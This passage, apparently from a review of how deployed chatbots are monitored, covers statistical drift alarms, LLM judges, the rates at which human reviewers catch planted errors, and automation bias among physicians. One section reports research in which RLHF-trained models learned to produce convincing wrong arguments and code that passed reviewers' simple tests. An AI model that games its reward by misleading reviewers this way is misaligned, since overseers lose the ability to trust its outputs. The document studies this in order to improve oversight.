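For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased even if the judge is biased, as long as the human sample is random and the human verdicts are correct. A poor judge makes the estimate less precise. Mani, Xu and colleagues (*No Free Lunch*, 2025) proved that when the operator estimates the best λ from the data, the method beats human labels alone only if the judge's grades correlate with the human ones strongly enough for the sample size. A clinic with few human labels and a weak judge would do better to use the human labels alone.

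When people review some answers more often than others, weighting and grades from model judges can be used together to correct the estimate. Gao and colleagues combine them in an anytime-valid estimate. On data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, their method needed about 870 human labels to narrow the estimate to a range of 10 percentage points, while the best competing method needed about 1,100.

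### Continuous monitoring with few human verdicts

*Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) applied this idea to the betting tests from the previous section, for operators who collect only occasional labels. *Extending Prediction-Powered Inference through Conformal Prediction* (2025) added a variant for data that change over time. Both papers tested monitoring on a model that predicts the type of forest on a piece of land.

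Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, tested a monitor that uses human and model verdicts to estimate a model's average error rate since launch. The monitor calculates an anytime-valid lower limit on that rate and raises an alarm when this limit exceeds an upper limit on the original error rate by more than a set tolerance. In their experiment, a small language model answered multiple-choice questions, with one true label and 15 unlabelled answers at each step. After step 200, they switched to questions that the model could not answer. The average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. Their monitor raised the alarm at about step 500, and one that used only the true labels did so at about step 530.

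The judge therefore saved about 30 of the 530 human labels. The alarm came sooner with a better judge, after about 450 steps on average with GPT-4.1 and 509 with a 3-billion-parameter model. The true labels came from answer keys, and by default the researchers allowed a false alarm in up to 25% of runs, five times the usual level.

An error rate averaged since launch also responds slowly after a long stable period. If the rate jumps from 10% to 25% after 200 answers, the average passes 15% after another 100, but if the jump comes after 2,000 answers, the average needs another 1,000 to pass 15%. The same monitor can track the squared gap between confidence and outcome instead of the error rate, which makes it sensitive to overconfidence. However, that gap also grows when questions become harder and the system rightly becomes less confident.

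*Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for the open-source library glide, shows what such delays could mean in a small service. It simulates an assistant that has 100 conversations a week. A model judge grades all of them, and people grade 20. The assistant invents facts in 28% of conversations at first, and the alarm threshold is 30%. After week 15, the rate starts climbing towards 63%. Testing each week separately gives a false alarm in week 10. The anytime-valid monitor gives its alarm in week 38, when the true rate is about 55%. Detecting the rise even this late required a lenient setting, under which up to 30% of stable systems would eventually set off a false alarm. Twenty human verdicts a week are too few for a service in which invented facts could injure someone.

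### When the judge itself changes

The model judge usually runs on a commercial service as well, and its provider may update it without notice. The effect on the estimated error rate depends on how the operator corrects the judge's grades. If people keep grading a fresh random sample and the correction uses only verdicts from the same period, a change in the judge makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. Reusing an old correction can bias it. In the example above, the operator adds 4 points to the judge's 8%, giving 12%. If an update makes the judge more lenient, so that it marks only 5% as wrong, the old correction gives 9%, and the chatbot appears to have improved although it has not changed.

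Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, studies services that treat a strong model judge's verdicts as the truth. Li proposes an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers that people grade once and the judge regrades at regular intervals. Because the answers never change, any shift in the judge's grades means the judge must have changed. A second betting test monitors these grades for shifts. If it raises an alarm before the main test does, or soon after, the software attributes the drift to the judge instead of the system.

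When Li switched the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, regrading the anchors exposed the change in all 60 runs, after about 500 items. The judge regraded one of 200 anchors after every fifth new item. With 50 anchors and one regrading per 20 items, the method detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs. Li also gave the judge stricter instructions, which made the product appear to get worse. With a generous waiting period before it attributed a change to the system, the software correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. A rolling test at the 5% level, which he describes as common industry practice, gave false alarms in 75% of runs without any change.

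Even a judge that never changes may grade a new version of the chatbot less accurately than the old one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an operator can apply a judge's known error rates to new material if those rates depend only on whether an answer is right. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found cases that did not meet this condition. On biology questions, one judge's catch rate exceeded its false-flag rate by 38 percentage points for one model's answers, but by only 9 points for another's. Using one model's correction for the other could reverse which appeared more accurate. An anchor set of old answers would not reveal such a difference, so an operator who replaces the base model needs new human labels for the new model's answers.

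### SAGE at LinkedIn

People's grades can be wrong too, and a judge can help find the mistakes. Le, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe how LinkedIn grades the results of its job and people searches. Product experts wrote grading rules and graded a few hundred examples from 0 to 4. A large language model then graded the same examples by the same rules. When its grade differed from an expert's, the team read its reasoning and decided whether the judge, the human grade or the rules were wrong.

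The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For people search, kappa started at 0.67. Correcting mistakes in the human grades, found using the judge, raised it to 0.71. Often the judge had found evidence that the expert had overlooked deep in a long profile. Three rounds of changes to the rules and the scoring raised kappa to 0.77, compared with 0.83 among the experts themselves. LinkedIn then trained a smaller model to imitate the judge, at about 1/92 of the cost. During one fault in the live search, this model's grades showed a 40% rise in poor matches within a week, but the measure based on users' behaviour barely moved.

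Part of the gain in agreement came from moving the human grades closer to the judge's. Experts approved each change, but they reviewed cases where the judge had already given reasons for a different grade, and this procedure cannot find mistakes that the judge and the experts both make. Search results are also simpler to grade than a conversation, in which an error may depend on something the user said five messages earlier. LinkedIn's team kept numbered versions of its rules because revising them could change the scores even when the search system stayed the same. A clinic that changes what counts as a wrong answer should expect its calibration figures to shift in the same way.

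*WhoSaidIt* (2026) guards against the judge's influence by showing annotators the model's output only after they have made their own decision. Its annotators marked what a text reveals about the speaker, for instance that he is male or a vegetarian. For eight of nine labels, more than 90% of their marks were correct, but they often missed about half of what they should have marked. These figures come from texts chosen because of disagreements, which probably exaggerates the misses. If reviewers of chatbots behave similarly, they will raise few false flags but miss many errors.

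### What missed errors do to an alarm

The system from the previous section claims 90% confidence but is right only 75% of the time, so 25 of every 100 answers are wrong. If its reviewers catch 60% of wrong answers and never flag a right one, they flag 15 of those 25, and the measured accuracy is 85%.

The betting test then uses the wrong figures. For a bet on 75% accuracy, with the same multipliers as before, the logarithm of the stake now changes on average by 0.85 ln 0.833 + 0.15 ln 2.5, or about −0.018, per label. The stake typically shrinks, although the system is badly overconfident. A lucky start may still bring the stake to 20 and raise the alarm, but roughly half of such tests would never do so.

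| Catch rate | Measured accuracy | Labels until the alarm, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | about 32 |
| 80% | 80% | about 80 |
| 70% | 82.5% | about 300 |
| 60% | 85% | the stake typically shrinks |
| 40% | 90% | the stake typically shrinks |

The stake stops growing when the catch rate falls to about 66%, and below that the test will probably fail. Splitting the stake between bets on 75% and 85% would protect the tester better, giving an alarm after about 300 labels at a catch rate of 60%. But at a catch rate of 40%, the measured accuracy is exactly the 90% the system claims, so no bet on these labels can detect the overconfidence.

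False flags, by contrast, can raise an alarm about a calibrated system. Suppose the system is right 90% of the time, and reviewers catch 60% of errors but also flag 10% of right answers. They flag 6 wrong and 9 right answers in every 100, so measured accuracy is again 85%. A bet on 85% would raise an alarm after about 245 labels, so the 5% limit on false alarms no longer holds.

### Correcting for the reviewer's mistakes

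If reviewers never flag a right answer, the correction is simple:

$$\text{true error rate}=\frac{\text{measured error rate}}{\text{catch rate}}$$

In the example, 15% divided by 0.60 gives the true 25%. With false flags, the general form is

$$e=\frac{m-f}{c-f}$$

where *e* is the true error rate, *m* the measured one, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-flag rate. If the same reviewers also flagged 10% of right answers, they would mark 22.5% of all answers as wrong, and (0.225 − 0.10)/(0.60 − 0.10) again gives 25%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues apply it to model judges and take human verdicts as the truth, but the algebra is the same for a human reviewer. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) likewise treats human labels as imperfect measurements of an underlying truth.

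The formula also shows that reviewers' mistakes shrink the measured change in the error rate to *c* − *f* times the true change. With a catch rate of 70% and a false-flag rate of 10%, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 60% appears as a fall from 84% to 66%.

A tester can adjust the bet for errors that reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 60% of errors and never flag a correct answer, they should flag 6% of answers when the system is calibrated at 90%, and 15% when its accuracy is 75%. The tester multiplies the stake by 0.15/0.06 = 2.5 for each flagged answer and by 0.85/0.94 = 0.904 for each other answer. At 75% accuracy, the test then needs about 58 labels on average to raise an alarm, compared with 32 with perfect reviewers. To stay within the limit on false alarms, the tester should assume the highest plausible catch rate, because better reviewers would flag more answers even from a calibrated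 system.

These corrections require the catch rate, which can be estimated by planting errors for reviewers to find. If they find 30 of 50, the estimate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 72%. A measured error rate of 15% could then mean a true rate anywhere from 21% to 33%, before allowing for chance in the 15% itself. If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the estimated catch rate will also be too high. Fiedler warns that such corrections become unstable when the catch rate is not much higher than the false-flag rate. With a catch rate of 30% and a false-flag rate of 10%, the formula divides by 0.20, which multiplies any mistake in the measured rate by five.

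The other way is double review, in which two people independently check the same answers. Suppose each correctly flags 15 errors in 100 answers, and they have 9 in common. The first reviewer found 9 of the second's 15 errors, which suggests a catch rate of 60% and a total of 15/0.60 = 25 errors, including 4 that neither person flagged. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) gives the general condition for such methods, which is that the labellers' mistakes must be independent once the truth and any recorded features of the case are taken into account. Two nurses with the same training may well break this condition by overlooking the same rare drug interaction. If the 100 answers contained 15 more errors that neither nurse could recognise, the estimated catch rate would still be 60%, but the real one would be about 38%.

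Reviewers' catch rate also changes over time. If the share of wrong answers rises from 12.5% to 20% while tired reviewers go from catching 80% of them to catching 50%, the measured error rate is 10% both before and after. An operator who measured the catch rate only once, at launch, would miss the increase in wrong answers.

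## Experiments on how many planted errors reviewers catch

All of these corrections depend on knowing the catch rate. Researchers have tried to measure it by giving doctors and other reviewers material with known mistakes. Most of these reviewers missed a large share of the mistakes.

### Four faulty replies to patients

The experiment closest to pre-send review of a health chatbot comes from Biro and colleagues, who published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Many patients now write to their doctors through an online portal, and more than 100 health systems use generative AI to help staff with the replies. Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area to handle 18 such messages in a simulation. Each message came with an AI draft that the physician could edit before "sending" it. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*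 describes the errors in the four faulty drafts:

- a misspelled medicine name;
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply about stomach viruses to the parent of a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the average participant missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts. For each of the four errors, at least 13 of the 20 physicians failed to correct it, and 15 failed to correct the last one. Only one physician corrected all four.

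Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four per draft must have edited something else and left the error in. A clinic that counts every edited draft as carefully checked would therefore overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors.

In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, 75% considered the drafts safe to use and 70% considered them accurate.

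With only 20 participants, these figures are imprecise. If 7 of 20 physicians catch an error, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 18% to 57%. The physicians may have been less careful because no real patient was at risk. Errors may also be far less common in practice than in the experiment, where 22% of the drafts were faulty. Every physician worked with drafts, so the experiment cannot show how many would have overlooked the child's ketoacidosis when writing their own reply.

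Even so, a catch rate near one third would defeat the monitoring described in the last section. The system that claims 90% confidence but is right only 75% of the time would appear to be right about 92% of the time, making it look slightly underconfident.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

A randomised trial can separate the effect of wrong advice from other causes of error, because only one group receives the mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose to consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. Half of them received the recommendations unmodified. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the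 six cases.

Three assessors, who did not know which group a physician was in, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians scored 84.9% on average with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

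These averages understate the effect of one wrong recommendation. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, a loss of 14 points across six cases is a loss of 28 points on each of those three. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 30% of the participants did not consult ChatGPT at all, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. However, the control group had good advice rather than none, so part of the difference may come from help that the other group did not receive.

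*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them much more likely to decide correctly, but incorrect advice lowered their accuracy well below what it was without advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports a weaker version of the same pattern. Suggestions from a language model improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain.

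All the physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. This is the kind of preparation that the EU's AI Act expects of overseers, and it did not prevent the harm. But the trial had no untrained group, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*. We therefore can't tell how much the course helped, if at all. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, recruited 72 physicians, again all AI-trained, to test a remedy.

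Doctors can also err by rejecting correct advice. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians, half of them with access to GPT-4, worked through complex cases. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily produce, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first impression or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but they tested none of these explanations. If dismissal is the cause, physicians who review a chatbot's drafts may sometimes replace good advice with worse, which a study that counts only missed errors would not show.

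Some of the deference is not specific to AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The physicians' accuracy suffered to a similar extent in both cases. Labeling a draft as AI-generated may therefore do little to make reviewers check it more carefully.

### How far experience protects

Hospitals could assign their most experienced staff to review if experience made enough of a difference. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists at three levels of experience. The radiologists used standard categories to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI product but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the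 next 40 were wrong.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on brain scans, both with and without AI. In some cases the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there. The table shows how often readers gave the right mammogram category, and how often they rated the brain scans with false AI marks as unremarkable.

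| Readers' experience | Mammograms, right suggestion | Mammograms, wrong suggestion | Brain scans, no AI | Brain scans, false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced mammogram readers gave the wrong category more than half the time. False findings had no visible effect on the most experienced readers of brain scans, but that result comes from only 30 ratings, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Sánchez cautions against applying the mammography figures to real screening, because the system was simulated, nothing depended on the readings, and the error rate of 12 in 40 was far above that of systems in clinical use.

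Readers may also relax when the software flags nothing. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. If reviewers of chatbot messages behave the same way, software that highlights doubtful passages will draw attention away from the errors it misses. An overconfident system would miss many errors.

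Experienced reviewers may also lose skill once they start working with AI. Sánchez reports a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. They found such growths in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI in the three months after. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as a different mix of patients, but the possible loss of skill is another reason for an operator to measure the catch rate more than once.

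### How training on human feedback hides errors

In the experiments so far, researchers chose or wrote the mistakes. A chatbot's own mistakes may be harder to notice, particularly if its developers have trained it to win people's approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) compares language models before and after RLHF, the preference training that also tends to raise a model's confidence.

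The study used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people with experience of reading tasks, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with access to the passage. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it on their own test cases. Reviewers earned more money for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

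For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used two reward models in training, one trained on people's verdicts on this kind of argument and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest available tests. They chose this reward because a pilot study had shown that people mostly write a few simple tests. Training hardly improved accuracy in any of the three cases, but human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points.

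The next table converts their results into catch rates. For a fair comparison, they counted only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Source of the reward | Catch rate before RLHF | Catch rate after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Verdicts on similar arguments | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Questions about a passage | General chatbot preferences | 53.3% | 29.8% |
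| Programming | Two simple tests | 70.4% | 52.1% |

After training, reviewers in the reading task rejected only about a third of the wrong answers. Tossing a coin would have rejected half of them, along with half of the right ones. Reviewers also marked more of the wrong arguments as right with full confidence than before.

In the reading task, reviewers used the full three minutes for both versions. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Laziness therefore does not explain the decline. The share of reviewers who got worse ranged from 71% in one reading experiment to 90% in programming, so a few gullible reviewers cannot account for the result either.

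The model's errors had changed instead. Before training, its arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were consistent, and the invented evidence looked plausible. Made-up economic statistics in one argument persuaded the reviewer. The trained model's programs were harder to read, had fewer of the common mistakes that people look for first, and passed the simple tests that reviewers wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the reviewer tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but often failed the reviewer's first test.

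When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, the model became more accurate and misled reviewers far less often. The misleading answers probably came from a reward that failed to penalize the errors reviewers miss, not from reinforcement learning in general. This matters for anyone who adapts a health or legal chatbot using users' ratings, because patients and clients are even less able than the reviewers to tell whether an answer is right.

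The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the effect would be as large in a current commercial system. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (fragments of text), which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read. Reviewers had three minutes, which was only enough to search for the relevant part. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or compare reviewers of different ability, and their reviewers judged single answers, not conversations.

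If the effect does carry over, correcting a measured error rate with an old catch rate can make the result too low. Suppose a chatbot gets 20% of its answers wrong both before and after an update, and reviewers never flag a right answer. If the update lowers the catch rate from 53.3% to 29.8%, as in the second row of the table, the measured error rate falls from 10.7% to 6.0%. Dividing the new figure by the old catch rate gives 11.2%, so the chatbot appears to have almost halved its errors although it has not improved. An operator who plants errors should therefore take them from the current version's real mistakes, because hand-written errors or errors from the previous version may be easier to spot.

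Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the errors from the model's internal activations. Other researchers had built a probe that almost perfectly recognised flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. A similar probe did little better than guessing on errors that arose from ordinary RLHF. A clinic that hopes to use a probe to catch the errors its reviewers miss needs to test it on errors of that kind.

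### When the user is the only reviewer

Most people who ask a chatbot about their health or homework have nobody else to check the answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised study of lay people who used language models for medical help. They tested the decisions people reached with a chatbot, rather than how many of its errors people noticed.

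Two groups of users can make equally accurate decisions with a chatbot but catch different shares of its errors. Suppose the chatbot gives the right advice in 90 of 100 cases. Users who follow all of its advice decide correctly 90 times and catch no errors. Users who catch five of the ten wrong answers but also reject five of the right ones decide correctly 90 times too, with a catch rate of 50%. A test of joint decisions measures how well people fare with a chatbot, which is what matters most to patients, but it doesn't give an auditor the catch rate they need.

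Students are poorly placed to catch a tutor's mistakes because they do not yet know the material. *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students* (2026) tested chatbots on university multiple-choice questions and then studied how their output affected students' answers. Smaller models were unreliable, and the better GPT-based ones still made errors. The output helped students in some tasks and hindered them in others. The user study was small, and the paper calls for a larger one to establish whether the effects are statistically significant. The study measured students' performance, not how many of the chatbot's errors they spotted.

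There appears to be no equivalent experiment with lawyers or legal advisers. The court filings with invented citations show only the errors that lawyers missed, not how many they caught. In a simple experiment, researchers could give advisers draft answers, some of which cite a case that does not exist and others of which leave out a deadline. The medical results suggest reporting the two kinds of error separately, because an adviser can look up a citation in a database but has to know the rule to notice that a deadline is missing.

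### Why reviewers miss rare errors

People tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Biro and colleagues suspected something similar in their results, since most of the drafts were sound and this may have lowered the physicians' vigilance.

Inattention is only one possible cause. The effect can also arise when a fully attentive reviewer tries to make as few mistakes as possible. Suppose each answer arouses some level of suspicion in the reviewer. Right answers average 0 on this scale and wrong ones average *d*. Both vary around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer flags every answer above a threshold *t*. If a share *p* of all answers is wrong, the threshold that produces the fewest mistakes, counting misses and false flags equally, is

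$$t=\frac{d}{2}+\frac{1}{d}\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

As errors become rarer, *p* falls and the threshold rises, because a suspicious-looking answer is now more likely to be right. With *d* = 2, the results for 1,000 answers are:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Catch rate | False-flag rate | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% | 421 | 79 |
| 20% | 62% | 4.5% | 124 | 76 |
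| 5% | 32% | 0.7% | 16 | 34 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% | 1 | 9 |

The reviewer's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is the same in every row. When the system's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, the number of errors that reach users falls from 34 to 9 per 1,000 answers. But the reviewer now catches only about one error per 1,000 answers, and nearly all of the protection comes from the system's own accuracy. At that error rate, a rule that relies on the reviewer to catch rare, serious mistakes adds little protection.

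The best threshold also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If a missed error is ten times as bad as a false flag and 5% of the system's answers are wrong, a reviewer using the best threshold catches about 75% of the errors and wrongly flags about 9% of the correct answers. The reviewer would then flag roughly 130 of the 1,000 answers instead of 22, which takes more time. An employer who praises speed and questions every unnecessary edit pushes reviewers to flag fewer answers.

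Most experiments plant errors far more often than a good system would make them. Four of 18 drafts were faulty in the patient-message study, 12 of 40 suggestions in the mammography test and three of six recommendations in the Pakistani trial. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) set out to study this problem in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, using mammograms from a group of women, half of whom had cancer. In a large Swedish screening trial that Sánchez reviews, ordinary reading found cancer in about 5 of every 1,000 women. If the prevalence effect applies to reviewers of chatbots, the catch rates above may overstate how many errors they would catch in a system that is usually right, although real consequences for patients could make reviewers more careful than they are in a simulation.

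A realistic test takes a lot of reviewer time. If planted errors make up 1% of the messages, a reviewer has to read 5,000 messages to see 50 of them. At 100 messages a day, that takes ten weeks, and if the reviewer catches about half of the errors, the estimated catch rate still has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

### Why reviewers do better with dictated notes

Some evidence is much more favourable to human review. Doctors have long dictated notes to speech-recognition software and had people correct the text. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of software that turns speech into clinical records, cites a finding that human review reduced clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. That is a reduction of almost 88%, whereas Biro's physicians corrected one third of faulty drafts.

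One plausible reason is that a reviewer can often check a dictated note against a recording or their memory of what the doctor said. A chatbot's reply has no such original. To check whether a child's vomiting might be ketoacidosis, the physician has to think through the diagnosis again, which is the work the draft was supposed to save.

Speech recognition and language models also make different kinds of errors. Speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context. In an orthodontic example from O'Kane and colleagues, software changed an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes, which a dentist would probably notice. Language models usually write fluent sentences that fit the subject, and training on human feedback may remove the clumsy errors first, as it did in Wen's experiments. But how obvious an error is does not fully explain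 whether reviewers catch it. In the patient-message study, at least 13 of 20 physicians overlooked a misspelled medicine name, an error as obvious as any in dictation.

O'Kane and colleagues also note that omissions may be especially hard to catch. They report that 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes contained invented material, and that the notes left out relevant content from 3.45% of the sentences in the transcript. Raters judged 44% of the inventions and 16.7% of the omissions serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Multiplying these figures gives about 0.6% of sentences for each type of error, so a reviewer who looks only for false statements could overlook about half of the serious errors. The patient-message study is weaker evidence on this point, because although physicians missed the ketoacidosis most often, only one or two more of them missed it than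 missed the other errors.

Reviewers also need enough time. In a simulation that O'Kane and colleagues cite, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. At that pace, a nurse who approves 100 chatbot messages a day would need seven and a half hours. But more time does not guarantee that reviewers will catch errors. The physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case and still did worse when the advice was wrong.

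Sánchez suggests that people gain most from AI when they can easily check its output, which would explain both the good and the bad results. In the Swedish screening trial, with almost 106,000 women, AI pointed radiologists to suspicious areas that they could inspect immediately. They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common. A diagnosis in fluent prose takes far more work to check. Sánchez presents this explanation as a hypothesis because no trial has varied how hard the output is to check while keeping the task the same.

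If he is right, the catch rate will differ between messages in the same service. A reviewer at a court's help desk could quickly check a filing fee against the official list, but might approve a fluent, wrong answer about whether a will is valid. An operator who planted only wrong fees would get a reassuring catch rate but learn little about how often reviewers catch the errors most likely to lose someone an inheritance.

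## Experiments on helping reviewers catch more errors

Reviewers often miss half or more of the mistakes, so researchers have looked for ways to help. An operator can show reviewers how certain the system was, make them think before they see its answer, add a second model that looks for errors, train them with planted mistakes, or redesign the job. All of these take time or produce false flags. In most of the experiments, the reviewers were not professionals in the subject.

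### Showing how sure the system is

A reviewer who knows which drafts the system is unsure about can spend more time on them. But most chat interfaces show only the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much information readers lose as a result. They recruited 301 Americans online. Each participant read 40 questions with a language model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o had answered short trivia questions. The researchers chose questions from across the models' range of confidence, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were right.

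The models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 75% to 78% of the time. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right answer about 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They also overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations increased their trust without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

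In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and participants adjusted their estimates accordingly. The researchers then analyzed only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, participants' estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones. But no participant used a system whose wording always matched its confidence, so the study cannot show whether people would still notice the hedges after hundreds of messages.

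Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make participants' own answers more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right in 39% of those cases. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know enough to correct it. Hedged wording might help a nurse or lawyer more, because they have more relevant knowledge and can hold a message back to look something up.

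### When the displayed confidence has drifted

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when an AI's displayed confidence doesn't match its accuracy. Their 126 participants guessed which of three places a city photograph showed, saw an AI suggestion with a confidence percentage, and could then change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for every group, but its average displayed confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

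Participants followed wrong advice 28% of the time when the AI's displayed confidence was accurate and 41% of the time when it was 10 points too high. Only 26% of the latter group noticed that the AI was overconfident. The AI's advice raised that group's accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 11.9 in the group shown accurate confidence. When the displayed confidence was 10 points too low, participants rejected more good advice and gained only 6.5 points.

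Reviewers would face the same problem after an update that raised a chatbot's confidence but not its accuracy, and most would probably not notice. The experiments with users who push back showed that calibration can also drift by much more than 10 points.

In a second experiment with 126 new participants, the researchers disclosed whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave feedback on each practice task. This time 74% of the group using the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and they followed its wrong advice less often. But they also came to distrust its correct advice, and their results did not improve significantly. An operator who finds that an AI's confidence figures have drifted would therefore do better to correct or remove them than to keep showing them with a warning.

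Showing ranks instead of percentages might be less fragile. If every confidence figure rises by the same amount, a label such as "among the least certain tenth of this week's drafts" still applies to the same drafts. The label would fail if an update damaged the ranking itself, as reinforcement learning damaged the ranking of Qwen3-8B's stated percentages.

### Making reviewers judge first

A reviewer who sees a finished draft may accept it without working out the answer independently. A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts this habit. Medicine and aviation already use such steps, including checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis.

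Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three forcing designs with simpler ones in a study of 199 online participants. For each pictured meal, participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI made suggestions, but it misidentified the ingredient to replace in a quarter of the meals. In the forcing designs, participants decided before they saw the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to see it. In the simpler designs, the suggestion appeared at once with an explanation. The table shows how often participants identified the right ingredient to replace.

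| Help from the AI | Right, all meals | Right when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% | 48% |

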